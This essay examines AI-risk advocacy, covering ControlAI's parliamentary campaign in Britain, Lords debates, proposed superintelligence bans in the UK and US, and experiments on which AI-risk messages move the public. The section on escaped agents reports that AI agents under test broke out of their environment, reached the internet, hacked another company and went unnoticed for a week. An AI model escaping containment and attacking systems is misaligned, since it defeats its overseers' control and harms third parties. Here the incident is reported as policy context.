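The critic who looked up five of the signatories after reading Alfour's essay found that only 35 of the 112 supporters sat in the House of Commons, which has 650 members. The other 77 supporters were peers or members of devolved legislatures, who have much less influence over national law. The critic also found that 33 MPs had signed a separate motion that February, and concluded that a fair number of MPs dislike AI in general, so it is not hard to get 35 of them to sign a critical statement. By May 2026, ControlAI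 had the support of roughly 46 MPs, about 7% of the Commons.

The statement is also easier to sign than it sounds, because its sentence about extinction reports what Nobel Prize winners, scientists and company heads have said. A signatory can endorse it without personally believing that AI might kill everyone, but does commit to the less alarming claim that superintelligence "would compromise national and global security".

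Only one of the five MPs in the critic's sample, Ben Lake, had discussed superintelligence in public, and only in a single Facebook post about meeting ControlAI. The critic doubted that any MP counted an AI takeover among their five main concerns.

Alfour answered that he meant only that the experts had misjudged what politicians would listen to, which was a narrower claim than the critic supposed. He is right about this, and the signatures of 35 MPs are enough to prove it. But the critic also fairly replied that some of those experts may have been recommending more money for government testing, or better tests, rather than silence for its own sake. The signatures do not show that ControlAI's approach does more good than theirs.

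lgonza tried to settle how impressive the signatures are by comparing ControlAI with eight other British campaigns. Zero Hour, which wants a new climate and nature law, won the backing of 246 parliamentarians in about five and a half years, or 45 a year. ControlAI's pace was about 94 a year, on a much less familiar subject. But the People's Pledge, which campaigned for a referendum on leaving the European Union, signed up 87 MPs in about a year, nearly twice as many MPs as ControlAI managed in 16 months. It had well-connected leaders and a sympathetic press. Friends of the Earth got 412 MPs to sign a motion for a climate law, with far more staff and some 200,000 letter writers, and the law passed in three and a half years.

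The comparison helps rebut the claim that anyone could collect 125 names. It can't show that candour explains the result, because the campaigns differed in almost everything else. The post's writers also have ties to ControlAI, which matters because they chose the comparators and scored each request for difficulty and novelty.

### What supporters said in the House of Lords

Parliamentary speeches are better evidence than signatures, because a speaker has to explain the concern in public. On January 8, 2026, Lord Fairfax of Cameron, a Conservative, opened a debate on keeping advanced AI under control by thanking ControlAI for its help with his speech (transcript on the website Parallel Parliament, 2026). He asked the government to publicly recognise that superintelligence threatens humanity with extinction, to prevent anyone from developing it in Britain, and to seek an international ban.

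ControlAI designs its pitch so that politicians can repeat it, and several peers used the same material. Lord Goldsmith quoted the 2023 statement and Amodei's 3% figure. Baroness Foster said that developers grow AI rather than build it piece by piece. Baroness Cass left out some of her quotations because colleagues had already used them.

Not everyone had taken up the same message. Baroness Kidron, whom ControlAI's *Campaign Statement* lists as a supporter, spoke mainly about Britain's dependence on American technology companies. She said that AI would escape control because people had built systems for which nobody was responsible, not because it had suddenly become clever. Baroness Bennett of the Green Party was sceptical about human-level AI and talked about a power cut in Berlin. Fairfax already believed the case that ControlAI helped him make. He had first raised the subject in the Lords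 in his twenties, after reading a book about it.

Three weeks later Lord Hunt, a Labour peer who also thanked ControlAI, asked about an international moratorium on superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's transcript for January 29 shows mixed replies. Lord Strasburger said a moratorium and binding international rules were humanity's only hope, while Lord Stevenson wanted the minister to confirm that the government had no plan to suppress superintelligence.

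Two of the doubtful peers asked for narrow safety measures. Lord Tarassenko thought nobody could enforce a moratorium, but he wanted the government to consult on forcing companies to open their models to official testing. Baroness Neville-Jones thought a moratorium desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was president, and proposed that companies report on their work and submit to audits. In this debate, talk of extinction prompted calls for modest rules, which advocates of narrow messages fear it will make harder to support. However, these peers had chosen to attend, so they may not be typical of lawmakers.

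ControlAI was not solely responsible for Parliament's interest. When MPs debated AI safety in December 2025, the opening speaker thanked two people from PauseAI, a group that campaigns to halt the most advanced AI work (Parallel Parliament, 2025). PauseAI UK (2026) says it helped organise that debate and gathered more than 60 politicians' signatures on a letter of its own. Ministers also used strong language early on. Peter Kyle gave his warning about loss of control only about two months after ControlAI began its outreach.

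Critics point out that the House of Lords has limited power and debates several subjects on a normal day. The government's answers were cautious. In February 2026 Baroness Berger, who became the campaign's most prominent voice in the Lords, asked when superintelligence might arrive. According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Leong replied for the government that some experts thought AI could exceed human abilities by 2030, and pointed to the government's AI Security Institute, which assesses serious AI risks.

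### The escaped agents and the proposed bans

In March 2026 Alex Sobel, a Labour MP who supports ControlAI, proposed an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. ControlAI helped draft the amendment, and 11 MPs from three parties co-sponsored it. It would let a minister order data centres or AI systems to shut down in an emergency. It would also require a report on possible causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

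That July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken out of their test environment, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face, another AI company. *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?* (Ahmed, 2026) cites reports that an agent was loose for a week before OpenAI noticed. The Commons science committee opened its September letter to the new AI minister, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), with the escape. In *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* (PoliticsHome), Sobel also used the escape to argue for his proposed shutdown power and a new bill banning superintelligence.

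The sequence gives some support both to the view that events move politicians and to the view that briefings do. The escape drew more official attention in two months than most briefings could. But when it happened, an MP who had worked with ControlAI already had a relevant amendment before Parliament. Without the earlier briefings, the same news might have led to a few questions and no proposal.

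Sobel introduced his bill on September 8. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* reports that ControlAI drafted it and that bills from individual members rarely become law. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers, including 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service, asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to support the bill and to use Britain's G20 presidency to seek a global agreement. The government refused, according to *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026). *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026) adds that the government was still exploring narrower measures against national security risks.

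The 70 or so names on the letter help show how seriously politicians took the earlier statement, which had 125. The letter asked for a specific prohibition that the government opposed, yet it attracted more than half as many names as the mild statement. Some of the politicians who signed the statement were evidently serious about it. Alfour's prediction of harder steps has held up so far, though the next step requires a majority.

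Politicians also tend to turn the warning into a more familiar concern. Baroness Berger told Ahmed that AI companies were racing towards an existential threat, but she also counted serious investment in British AI as success, because the country was being "left behind". AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI ending the human species within ten years at more than 10%, and that when MPs questioned Burnham afterwards, he spoke of "risks to national security". An advocate can warn an official about extinction and find the official making a competitiveness or security argument a few months later. ControlAI's own statement makes this easy by calling superintelligence a security threat.

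American politicians have gone further with much less help from ControlAI, which had the equivalent of about one full-time person briefing Congress in its first nine months there. The head of a French think tank that briefs officials on AI said that 40 sitting members of Congress had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by mid-2026, up from a handful in early 2023, but that only about three had reached the stage of serious action. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had proposed compulsory tests for scheming and loss of control, and Bernie Sanders had also introduced a bill. Members of both parties then introduced an AI Kill Switch Act in July.

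This growth is some of the better evidence that improvements in AI, and the events they lead to, have influenced politicians more than briefings have. It isn't conclusive, because Soares and many others were also talking to Congress at the time.

When Sanders promoted his proposed ban in September 2026, he told fellow politicians that "Candidates have got to start talking about it now" (Wu, 2026, *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban*). The bill's prison terms resemble existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, according to Global News' *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*. A legislator who compares AI with nuclear weapons in a bill's penalties section plainly takes the large risk seriously.

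Opponents then attacked the bill's definitions. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. A criminal law has to define superintelligence more precisely than a speech does, so advocates who persuade a legislator of the danger still have to supply a definition that a court could apply.

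In Canada, one ControlAI staff member met about 100 lawmakers in nine months, and Andrea credits this work with a series of parliamentary hearings on AI risk and superintelligence. Two people from ControlAI testified, as did several allies who also give the candid warning, such as Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute. The hearings put that warning on the official record, but a witness list so favourable to it does not show what the members concluded.

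### Grading the campaign by its outcomes

On the scale set out at the beginning, the campaign has clearly won attention. Legislators gave it 45 minutes, asked for the articles and held debates. The campaign has also won some agreement, though how much is uncertain because people could sign the statement for different reasons.

By 2025, some British politicians had publicly connected AI with extinction, despite fears that none would. A smaller group has since taken steps that required more commitment than a signature, including sponsoring the shutdown amendment and asking a prime minister to back a ban. Sobel has probably done as much as a backbencher can.

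No law has followed. The British government rejected the ban, and the proposed American ban faces a Congress that its supporters do not control. There is also no sign yet that the campaign has made extinction less likely. AI companies were still racing to build more capable systems in late 2026.

The possible harm is harder to measure, because ControlAI's figures count its supporters but don't show how the half of its audience who declined to sign reacted afterwards. Some of them may have become less willing to meet anyone who works on AI safety, which is the harm that cautious advocates fear. ControlAI steadily got new meetings, which suggests that no general backlash had formed in Parliament, but other groups may still have been harmed.

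### A trial that could settle it

Researchers could test the effect of candour by inviting legislators to a briefing on "the risks of advanced AI" and assigning them to one of three groups only after they accept. One group would get a candid briefing like ControlAI's. A second would spend the same 45 minutes on fraud, hacking and other present dangers. A third would wait a year for its meeting, which would show how much opinion changed without a briefing as AI improved.

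Every briefing would have to end with the same request, such as sponsoring a bill to let a public body test AI models. Otherwise nobody could tell whether legislators were reacting to the risk or to the request. The same people would give both kinds of briefing. Outsiders would rate recordings of the briefings for the speaker's confidence, since Soares's theory predicts that a halfhearted speaker would fail with either kind. Staff giving the milder briefing would answer truthfully if a legislator asked about extinction. Legislators who share an office would have to get the same version, given how far Zelizer's briefings spread between office mates.

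The researchers would then track the legislators' speeches, written questions, sponsorships and votes for a year, using coders who did not know which briefing each legislator had received. At the end of the year, an unrelated AI group would invite all the legislators to another meeting. If fewer of those who had received the candid briefing accepted, cautious advocates would have their first solid evidence that candor leads legislators to dismiss advocates.

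The main obstacle is sample size. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in signatures from 33% to 50%, at the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, researchers would need about 130 legislators in each of the two briefed groups. They would need larger groups to detect a difference in active support, which is rarer. If 4% of legislators became active allies after a mild briefing and 10% after a candid one, as in the invented example near the start, each group would need about 280. At their past rate, ControlAI's three British staff would take almost five years to hold the 560 meetings this requires. The American state legislatures have more than 7,000 members, and a dozen briefers working at the same pace could hold the 560 meetings there in about 14 months.

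## Which AI risks move the public to act

ControlAI's staff had 45 minutes to explain AI extinction risk to lawmakers who had agreed to meet them, but most members of the public will give a campaign only a few seconds. Advocates also want different things from the public. A lawmaker can sponsor a bill, while voters can mostly sign petitions, write to representatives, join protests and vote, which matters only if many of them do it.

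Advocates don't have to persuade people that AI has a downside. In April 2026, according to Simperl's *More fear than hope* (2026), only 28% of the British public thought AI would create more jobs than it eliminated, compared with two-thirds of employers. But few people put AI near the top of their worries. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) reports that people in five countries ranked it below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment.

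Researchers have run two experiments to find out which AI risks would turn this mild concern into action. Extinction came last in both, but the top risk differed. The published results give little indication of how many more people any message would move to act.

### How best-worst scaling works

Trippenbach and Scala work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to engage the public on AI. On October 20 and 21, 2025, they and two colleagues tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans. They wrote three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk.

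They used best-worst scaling, also called maximum difference scaling or MaxDiff. Each respondent sees four messages picked at random and chooses the most and least compelling, then repeats this with another four, 15 times in all. This is easier than ranking all 18 messages, and it avoids the common problem of some people rating everything nine out of ten.

Each respondent sees 60 messages (15 questions with four messages each), so each of the 18 messages appears about 3.3 times per person, or about 3,540 times across 1,063 people. A simple score subtracts the number of times people chose a message as worst from the number of times they chose it as best, then divides the result by the number of times it appeared.

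Suppose a message about jobs appeared 3,540 times, and people chose it as best 1,400 times and as worst 500 times. Its score would be the difference, 900, divided by 3,540, or about +0.25. A message about extinction with the best and worst counts reversed would score about −0.25. If people chose at random, every message would be best in about a quarter of its appearances and worst in another quarter, so it would score about zero.

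In best-worst scaling, every question produces one best and one worst, so the messages' scores must average about zero, and some message must come last even if all 18 are excellent. Suppose the jobs message would get 12 people in 1,000 to write to their representative and the extinction message would get 11. If respondents could sense that small difference, they would rank extinction below jobs every time they compared the two, just as they would if the numbers were 120 and 1. An advocate would treat those two situations very differently, but best-worst scaling gives the same result for both.

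The respondents also only predicted their own behaviour. The researchers wanted to know which messages would make people likely to sign a petition or contact a representative, but did not ask anyone to do either.

### Jobs and children against extinction

Messages about jobs had the highest average score, and those about children also did very well. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly. People were more likely to pick messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least persuasive, and existential risk scored lowest.

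Trippenbach and colleagues conclude that a message's theme matters more than its presentation. Within each theme, they tested approaches such as stating a risk directly, appealing to what most people think, or telling a small story. Messages about jobs and children beat those on other themes with every approach, though stating the risk directly helped both.

However, each theme had only three messages, so one bad message could lower its average a lot. One of the mental health messages was in the voice of someone whose AI therapist had left them unsure what was real, and respondents disliked it. Without that message, mental health would have averaged about zero, in the middle of the themes. The result for extinction also depends on just three messages, and better-written ones might have scored higher. The researchers acknowledge that they tested a tiny fraction of the possible messages.

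Responses varied somewhat by age and politics. People over 65 responded most strongly to the messages about jobs and children, although few of them work or have young children at home. The researchers suspect they were thinking as grandparents. People aged 25 to 34 preferred the messages about inequality, and Trump voters were among the most receptive to those about weapons. Existential risk was the weakest or second weakest theme in most demographic groups, but it ranked fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, even though the paper's summary calls it the weakest in every group.

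The jobs message is also less likely to move people to political action than its score suggests. In focus groups, people cared a great deal about their work but rarely connected it with politics, and they often thought it was up to them to retrain or protect their position. Someone who thinks this way might choose the jobs message as the most compelling, then take a data analysis course rather than write to Congress. Children's safety has less of this problem, since few parents think a child should deal with a manipulative chatbot alone.

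### The British trial and its petition

Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial that came closer to measuring action. It tested 11 arguments about AI on 3,467 people, as the lab explains in Waging Nonviolence's *The data center fight is going global* (2026). The arguments covered harms such as pollution, job losses, biased algorithms, surveillance and extinction. The arguments about environmental harm did most to make people willing to act. Those about job losses, which people mention most often without prompting, had much less effect, and those about extinction had the least.

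A technology founder's post, *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, reports some results from the trial, which the lab ran with British adults in March 2026 after preregistering its plan. On an index of willingness to act, environmental harms scored 100, jobs 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14. By the end, more than a quarter of the participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation.

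The 14 is an index score that compares the extinction argument with the highest-scoring one, the environmental argument, which the researchers set at 100. Neither score is the percentage of people willing to act. If the index is proportional to each argument's effect, and the environmental argument raised willingness to act by 10 points on a 100-point scale, then the extinction argument raised it by 1.4 points. If the environmental argument raised it by only two points, the extinction argument raised it by about 0.3, and neither had much effect.

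The petition could settle this, because signing is an act and the share of people who sign is easy to interpret. But the reported figure, more than a quarter, is for all participants combined. Neither the lab's article nor the founder's post gives the share who signed after reading each argument, or the share who would have signed without reading one. Some people will sign almost any reasonable petition at the end of a survey, so the total doesn't show that any of the arguments worked.

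The number of participants also limits what the petition could show. *How to mobilize people on AI risk*, the lab's funding request on Manifund, describes a plan to have different participants read about different harms. If the lab divided 3,467 people evenly among 11 arguments, about 315 read each one. With about a quarter of them signing, the rates for two arguments would have to differ by roughly seven percentage points to be statistically significant at the usual threshold. A scale of willingness can detect smaller differences, but it measures what people say they would do rather than whether they act.

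Social Change Lab warned in the request that messages which work in an experiment may not work in a real campaign. The lab's recent funders included the Climate Emergency Fund, which has moved more than a third of its 2026 grants to groups organising around data centres and AI. This connection to one side of the subject is a reason to read the lab's advice to climate campaigners with some care, but not to reject the trial, because preregistration makes it harder for a researcher to pick out a convenient result afterwards.

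### Where the two experiments disagree

| | American test, October 2025 | British trial, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,063 | 3,467 |
| Material | 18 messages on six themes | 11 arguments |
| Main measure | Best and worst choices | Willingness to act, plus a petition |
| Top result | Jobs, with children also high | Environmental harm |
| Jobs | First | 58 on an index where the top is 100 |
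| Extinction | Last | Last, at 14 |

The different winners are not much of a contradiction, because neither experiment included the other's strongest competitor. The American test had no environmental message. The British trial covered harm to relationships, but not the specific case of children and AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). The founder suspects in the post that this case would have scored much higher than 38. In Seismic's survey, 69% of parents worried about their child forming a romantic relationship with an AI.

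The difference in the results for jobs is harder to explain, since both experiments included them. Americans may worry more about losing work because they have weaker labour protections than the British. The focus groups also suggest that jobs do well when people choose the most compelling message, but less well when people are asked to act. If so, an advocate should trust the British result more, because she needs people to act.

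News can also change how the public ranks these risks. The British researchers noticed that anger about child safety rose sharply in people's written answers during the week of the scandal over Grok, a chatbot that people had used to make fake nude images. An advocate who planned a year's campaign around one month's ranking could easily focus on the wrong harm.

Opinion in the seats that decide elections can matter more than the national average. *UK Compass*, which draws on a survey of 2,911 British adults, finds stronger views on children's safety in those seats. A campaign that wants to worry MPs who might lose could therefore gain more from a message about children than from a slightly more popular one about water use.

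### Anger and signatures

Anger was the emotion most closely associated with action in the British trial, ahead of fear and anxiety. In the post, the founder makes the stronger claim that only anger predicted action. This might help explain why extinction did badly. Residents who object to a data centre can be angry with a company and a council, whereas someone who hears that everyone may die is more likely to be frightened and may not know whom to blame.

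The researchers assigned the arguments at random, but they couldn't randomize how angry people felt. People who were already hostile to technology companies may have been both angrier and more willing to sign, whatever they had read. The result therefore doesn't show that making people angrier will get an advocate more signatures.

Evidence from real petitions gives another reason for caution. *Moral outrage predicts the virality of petitions for change on social media* analyses nearly 1.3 million posts on X that linked to 24,785 petitions. Posts that expressed more outrage got more likes and reposts, and petitions that spread further got more signatures. But among petitions that had spread equally far, those with more outrage had fewer signatures. Outrage seems to help a petition reach people without making them more likely to sign it. Some users may also feel they have done their part by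 reposting it.

These petitions covered all kinds of causes, and outrage was not randomly assigned here either. Still, advocates who write angry posts should track how many signatures they get, as well as how many reposts.

### Three explanations for the weakness of extinction

Trippenbach and colleagues propose that extinction messages fail because people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and can't relate the danger to their own lives. They call their use of this psychology "inferential" because nobody has tested these mechanisms directly on messages about AI. Advocates may therefore be giving up on a message they could improve, although a better slogan won't help much if the explanation is right.

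**Avoiding thoughts of death.** This explanation comes from terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to their existing view of the world. Trippenbach and colleagues infer that a phrase as blunt as the title of Soares and Yudkowsky's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, will catch people's attention and then make them dismiss it.

In a 1994 experiment, Jeff Greenberg and colleagues had American students write about either their own death or watching television. The students then read one essay that praised the United States and another that criticised it. Those who had written about death more strongly preferred the author who praised their country.

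That finding has not held up well. Many Labs 4, a replication project published in 2022, repeated the experiment in 17 laboratories with 1,550 participants after exclusions and did not find the effect under any of its conditions. Defenders of the theory, including one of its founders, objected that the project had departed from its original plan and that a stricter analysis of some of the data did show an effect. A 2010 review of 277 experiments also found a fairly strong effect on average. But journals have tended to publish successes, so an effect can look strong in a review of published experiments even when it is small or absent. The Many Labs result deserves more weight because the project published its outcome regardless of what it found.

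Even if thinking about death reliably makes people prefer a patriotic essay, that doesn't show it makes them reject a warning about AI. The American message test also fits the explanation poorly, because messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, and they did better than messages about existential risk. The researchers' best example of an AI story that gripped the public is the suicide of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in a chatbot. If people turned away from AI messages because they mentioned death, they should have turned away from that story too.

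People tend to underestimate exponential growth. If the computing power behind AI doubled every six months, it would be about 1,000 times as large after five years, and many people would guess far less. Psychologists have found this mistake repeatedly since the 1970s, even among highly educated people who know about it.

It could well make a scenario such as *AI 2027* feel unrealistic, because the story depends on AI speeding up its own development. But an advocate doesn't have to mention growth to warn that companies are building something they may not be able to control. The explanation applies more to claims about how soon the danger will come than to the claim that it exists.

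**A takeover by superintelligence lacks personal reference.** People remember information better when they connect it with themselves. A parent can imagine her own child confiding in a chatbot, but she has no memory that resembles such a takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, did affect public opinion. Trippenbach and colleagues explain this obvious counterexample by arguing that people knew what had happened at Hiroshima and that millions could still remember bombed cities.

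This is the most convincing of the three explanations, although the original experiments measured memory rather than political action. Research on climate change offers some indirect support. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* (Sinclair, Mann and Falk, 2025) tested 17 approaches on 7,624 people and found that stressing social relevance did most to make them share news articles. Sharing an article takes little effort, but it is a kind of action.

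Advocates can apparently hold people's attention with a disaster that hasn't happened if they tell the story of a particular victim. *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* describes an experiment that compared stories about people harmed by AI. The most compelling story was about a victim of a nerve agent that an AI had designed, and it was the only one set in a hypothetical future. The others came from news reports. A personal story can also fail, as the mental health message did in the American test.

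The founder's post attributes a somewhat different third barrier to Trippenbach and colleagues. This version suggests that a motivating story needs a victim to rescue, and that extinction leaves no survivors and gives the audience nothing to do. It leads to different advice, since an advocate who accepts it would give people a specific task, such as asking their MP to support Sobel's bill, as well as a more personal story.

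Both experiments took place before OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026 and hacked another company. The researchers reasonably called loss of control abstract in 2025, since the public had no familiar example of it. They might get a different ranking if they repeated the test now with a message about the escape.

### Whether extinction stories crowd out present harms

Some critics of the candid message fear instead that talk of extinction will work too well and distract people from biased algorithms, fraud and other harms that AI is already causing.

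Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, tested this in three preregistered survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. They showed participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, a source of immediate harm or a benefit, then asked what worried them. The headlines about catastrophe raised concern about catastrophe but, as *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence* notes, did not reduce concern about immediate harms. Participants worried more about immediate harms than about catastrophe throughout.

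This is good evidence that people can hold both worries. The headlines increased people's concern, which is also evidence against the idea that most people automatically reject a message about their own death. But Hoes and Gilardi measured concern, while the British trial measured willingness to act. Extinction headlines could make people more worried and still get fewer of them to act.

The experiments also can't rule out that some risks crowd out others elsewhere in politics. People can worry about a new risk without worrying less about the others, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on superintelligence can't spend it on benefit fraud, and a newspaper has limited space on its front page. Critics who fear distraction would need to check committee agendas and news coverage to see whether it happens there.

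### Polls on losing control of AI

Trippenbach and colleagues write that concern about losing control of AI has held steady at about 60% of people in various polls. The founder's post reports that it fell from 67% to 36% in two years, despite more warnings about extinction. If concern had really fallen that far, advocates of candour would have to ask whether their warnings had put people off.

Both figures are attributed to the Seismic Foundation, which surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries in June 2025. The claim of a two-year fall must therefore rely on an older figure, presumably from another survey with its own questions and list of countries. Trippenbach and Scala work at Seismic and argue that warnings about extinction have failed to mobilise people. A collapse in concern would have been some of their best evidence, but they describe concern as steady.

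A change in the question could explain most of the gap. If a pollster asks people how concerned they are about each of ten risks, they can express concern about all ten, and 60% might say they are concerned about loss of control. If the pollster asks them to choose their three biggest worries from the same list, some of those people will choose jobs, scams and deepfakes instead, and the figure could easily drop to 36% without anybody changing their mind. Advocates shouldn't cite the fall as a trend until someone asks the same question in the same countries in both years.

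Researchers at King's College London surveyed 2,055 British adults and found that the share who saw more risks than benefits in AI rose slightly between 2023 and 2026 and passed 50%, according to Roar News, a student newspaper at the university. This broader polling doesn't suggest a collapse in public concern about AI either.

The answers vary enormously with what pollsters ask:

| Question | People asked | Answer |
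|---|---|---|
| How concerned are you that future AI could threaten human survival? | Americans, September 2026 | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
| Are you concerned about losing control of AI? | Several countries, 2023 to 2025 | About 60% concerned |
| How likely is AI to cause extinction within 50 years? | Americans, 2023 | 22% moderately likely or more |
| How much do you worry about AI in everyday life? | Americans, 2023 | 72% little or not at all |
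| Which three things are most likely to cause human extinction? | British adults | 9% named AI without prompting |

The first figure comes from Quinnipiac, and the two from 2023 come from the research group Rethink Priorities. *Effective AI Outreach* calls it striking that so many people thought extinction fairly likely while so few worried about it. The two results are compatible, because 72% worried little or not at all, and the other 28% could include everyone who thought extinction moderately likely. But fewer than 10% of Americans worried a lot, so more than half of the 22% who thought extinction moderately likely must have been less worried than that.

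In the last row, 58% of British adults named climate change and 42% named nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction. About as many named AI as named natural disasters. Few people name AI unless a pollster brings it up.

Trippenbach and colleagues also used Google searches to see what people think about unprompted. Searches for "AI extinction" rose briefly in May 2023, when scientists and company heads signed their warning, and stayed very low afterwards. Searches for "AI suicide" were much higher in August 2025, after news coverage of Raine's death, and searches for "AI regulation" rose with them. The researchers admit that search data are volatile and don't predict lasting action. The comparison is also between a news event and a signed statement, and news events usually draw more searches, whatever the subject.

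### Average appeal and committed supporters

Trippenbach and colleagues favour mobilising people over everyday harms, then steering the resulting pressure towards rules that also cover catastrophe. Their ranking supports at most the first half of this strategy. It shows which message the average American prefers, but a campaign also needs a few people who will give up their weekends for it, and they may be far from average.

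Best-worst scaling is particularly bad at finding the minority of people whom a message strongly moves. Suppose one person in ten chooses an extinction message as best every time it appears, and the other nine always choose it as worst. Its score would be 0.1 minus 0.9, or −0.8, close to the lowest possible, even though a tenth of the population found it more compelling than any other message. The researchers come close to this point in a footnote, noting that warnings of mortal danger moved people like themselves to act. They conclude that such people are unusual, but those may be the people an organiser is looking for.

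One PauseAI organiser thought about this choice for about a year and reached the opposite conclusion from Trippenbach. The organiser had expected people who joined for any reason to come to worry about extinction, much as people who give up meat for the environment often come to care about animals. But recruiting people over other issues proved harder than expected. The organisers of a Facebook group of 80,000 opponents of AI-generated art agreed to share PauseAI's material, but nobody responded. Media campaigns about copyright got little attention.

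The organiser now wants PauseAI to put extinction first in everything it does, including protests about smaller matters. When the group accused Google DeepMind of breaking promises made at a summit in Seoul, its signs, speeches and comic sketch all gave extinction as a main reason to care.

This is one person's account of a few attempts, with no comparison group. The artists may have ignored PauseAI because it was asking them to help with its cause rather than theirs. An artist who mainly wants to be paid for her drawings also has little reason to join a group known for wanting to pause AI. A union or an artists' association might have done better with the same Facebook post, so the failure doesn't show that copyright is a weak subject.

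PauseAI's warnings about extinction haven't drawn large crowds. About 300 people came to its biggest protest, in London in February 2026, while local campaigns against data centres have drawn far more supporters in total. But travelling to a march takes more commitment than signing a petition about a nearby data centre, and a few hundred people that committed can run a campaign.

Organisers' experience is also biased, because they mostly meet people their current message has already attracted. One person who thinks the arguments for extinction risk are wrong wrote that they would refuse to join a movement devoted solely to that risk, but would join one about the harms that are plainly visible now. PauseAI's organisers would be unlikely to meet this person at a protest.

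## How public pressure changes policy

Public concern usually has to go through several steps before it leads to a new rule. People become concerned about a risk, and then enough of them come to rank it above other issues. Some of them organise, politicians start to think that ignoring them could lose them votes, and a legislature acts. A campaign can stall at any step, so getting people to a protest is not enough to change a law. Campaigns about AI have mostly stalled after the first step, with people concerned about the risks but not ranking them above other issues.

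Public pressure helped California pass a consumer privacy law in 2018. Californians had worried for years about companies collecting their data, but little had changed. Alastair Mactaggart, a property developer, then paid for a campaign to put a privacy measure on the November 2018 ballot. In March, news broke that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users, and public attention to the issue suddenly grew. Legislators find it hard to amend a law that voters have passed directly, so they and the technology companies had reason to prefer an ordinary statute. Mactaggart agreed to withdraw his measure if the legislature passed a privacy law by late June, and it did so in about a week. Voters strengthened the law two years later, and about 20 other states have since passed privacy laws.

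Few advocates can threaten a legislature with a ballot measure. Most have to convince a legislator that voters will remember at the next election what she did about AI, though voters may not remember. Matsusaka (2026) compared legislators' votes on laws with their constituents' votes on the same laws in state referendums. He found little support for the theory that legislators follow constituents because they want to be re-elected, and more for the theory that voters choose legislators who already think as they do. If he is right, an advocate may gain more by helping a sympathetic candidate win than by pressuring an incumbent who disagrees.

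### Why companies do best when few people are watching

The most famous evidence that public opinion has little effect on policy is *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), by the political scientists Gilens and Page. They studied 1,779 proposed policy changes that pollsters had asked Americans about, and checked whether each one happened within four years. For each proposal, they estimated support among people with middle incomes and among affluent people (those at the 90th income percentile), and recorded which side the main interest groups took. They then calculated how the chance of a change varied with the support of one group when the other two were neutral.

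| Whose support varies | Chance of change with low support | Chance of change with high support |
|---|---|---|
| Middle-income citizens | About 30% | About 30% |
| Affluent citizens | 18% | 45% |
| Interest groups | 16% | 47% |

Even when 80% of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43% of the time. The American system gives opponents many chances to stop a bill. Where at least one interest group took a side, most groups opposed the change in 55% of cases and favoured it in 36%. This puts AI safety advocates at a disadvantage because they need new laws, while a company that dislikes a bill only needs it to fail.

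The claim that ordinary citizens have almost no influence is less secure. Enns argued in *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation* (2015) that the middle class and the affluent want much the same things, so policy ends up roughly where the middle class wants it. Gilens replied in *The Insufficiency of "Democracy by Coincidence"* that getting your way because richer people agree with you is a poor substitute for influence. Enns answered in *Reconsidering the Middle* (2015) that few outcomes were at stake. He calculated that about 20 outcomes, or 1.1% of the proposals Gilens relied on, would have been different if the middle class had got its way as often as the affluent.

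A decade later, *How a Seemingly Innocuous and Intuitive Methodological Choice Confused a Generation* (Enns, 2026) identified a problem in the statistics. Gilens's earlier work had looked only at policies on which support among rich and poor differed by more than 10 percentage points. That restriction can produce Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern that holds within each of two groups vanishes when the groups are combined, even though it seems like the obvious way to find out whose preferences prevail.

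Suppose that among policies the rich like more than the poor do, those with 20% support from the poor pass 35% of the time, and those with 50% support pass 45% of the time. Among policies the poor like more, those with 50% support from the poor pass 25% of the time, and those with 80% support pass 35% of the time. In both groups, policies with more support from the poor are more likely to pass. But if the two groups are the same size and a researcher combines them, policies pass 35% of the time whether 20%, 50% or 80% of the poor support them, so the poor seem to have no influence.

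In 2014, Gilens and Page used a different method that covered all the policies at once. Enns shows that their results depend heavily on an assumption about errors in the polling data. Middle-income and affluent people have such similar preferences (a correlation of 0.94, where 1 would be a perfect match) that he doubts anyone can use these data to tell which group politicians followed. When he treated the public as a single group, public opinion and business groups both predicted policy about equally well.

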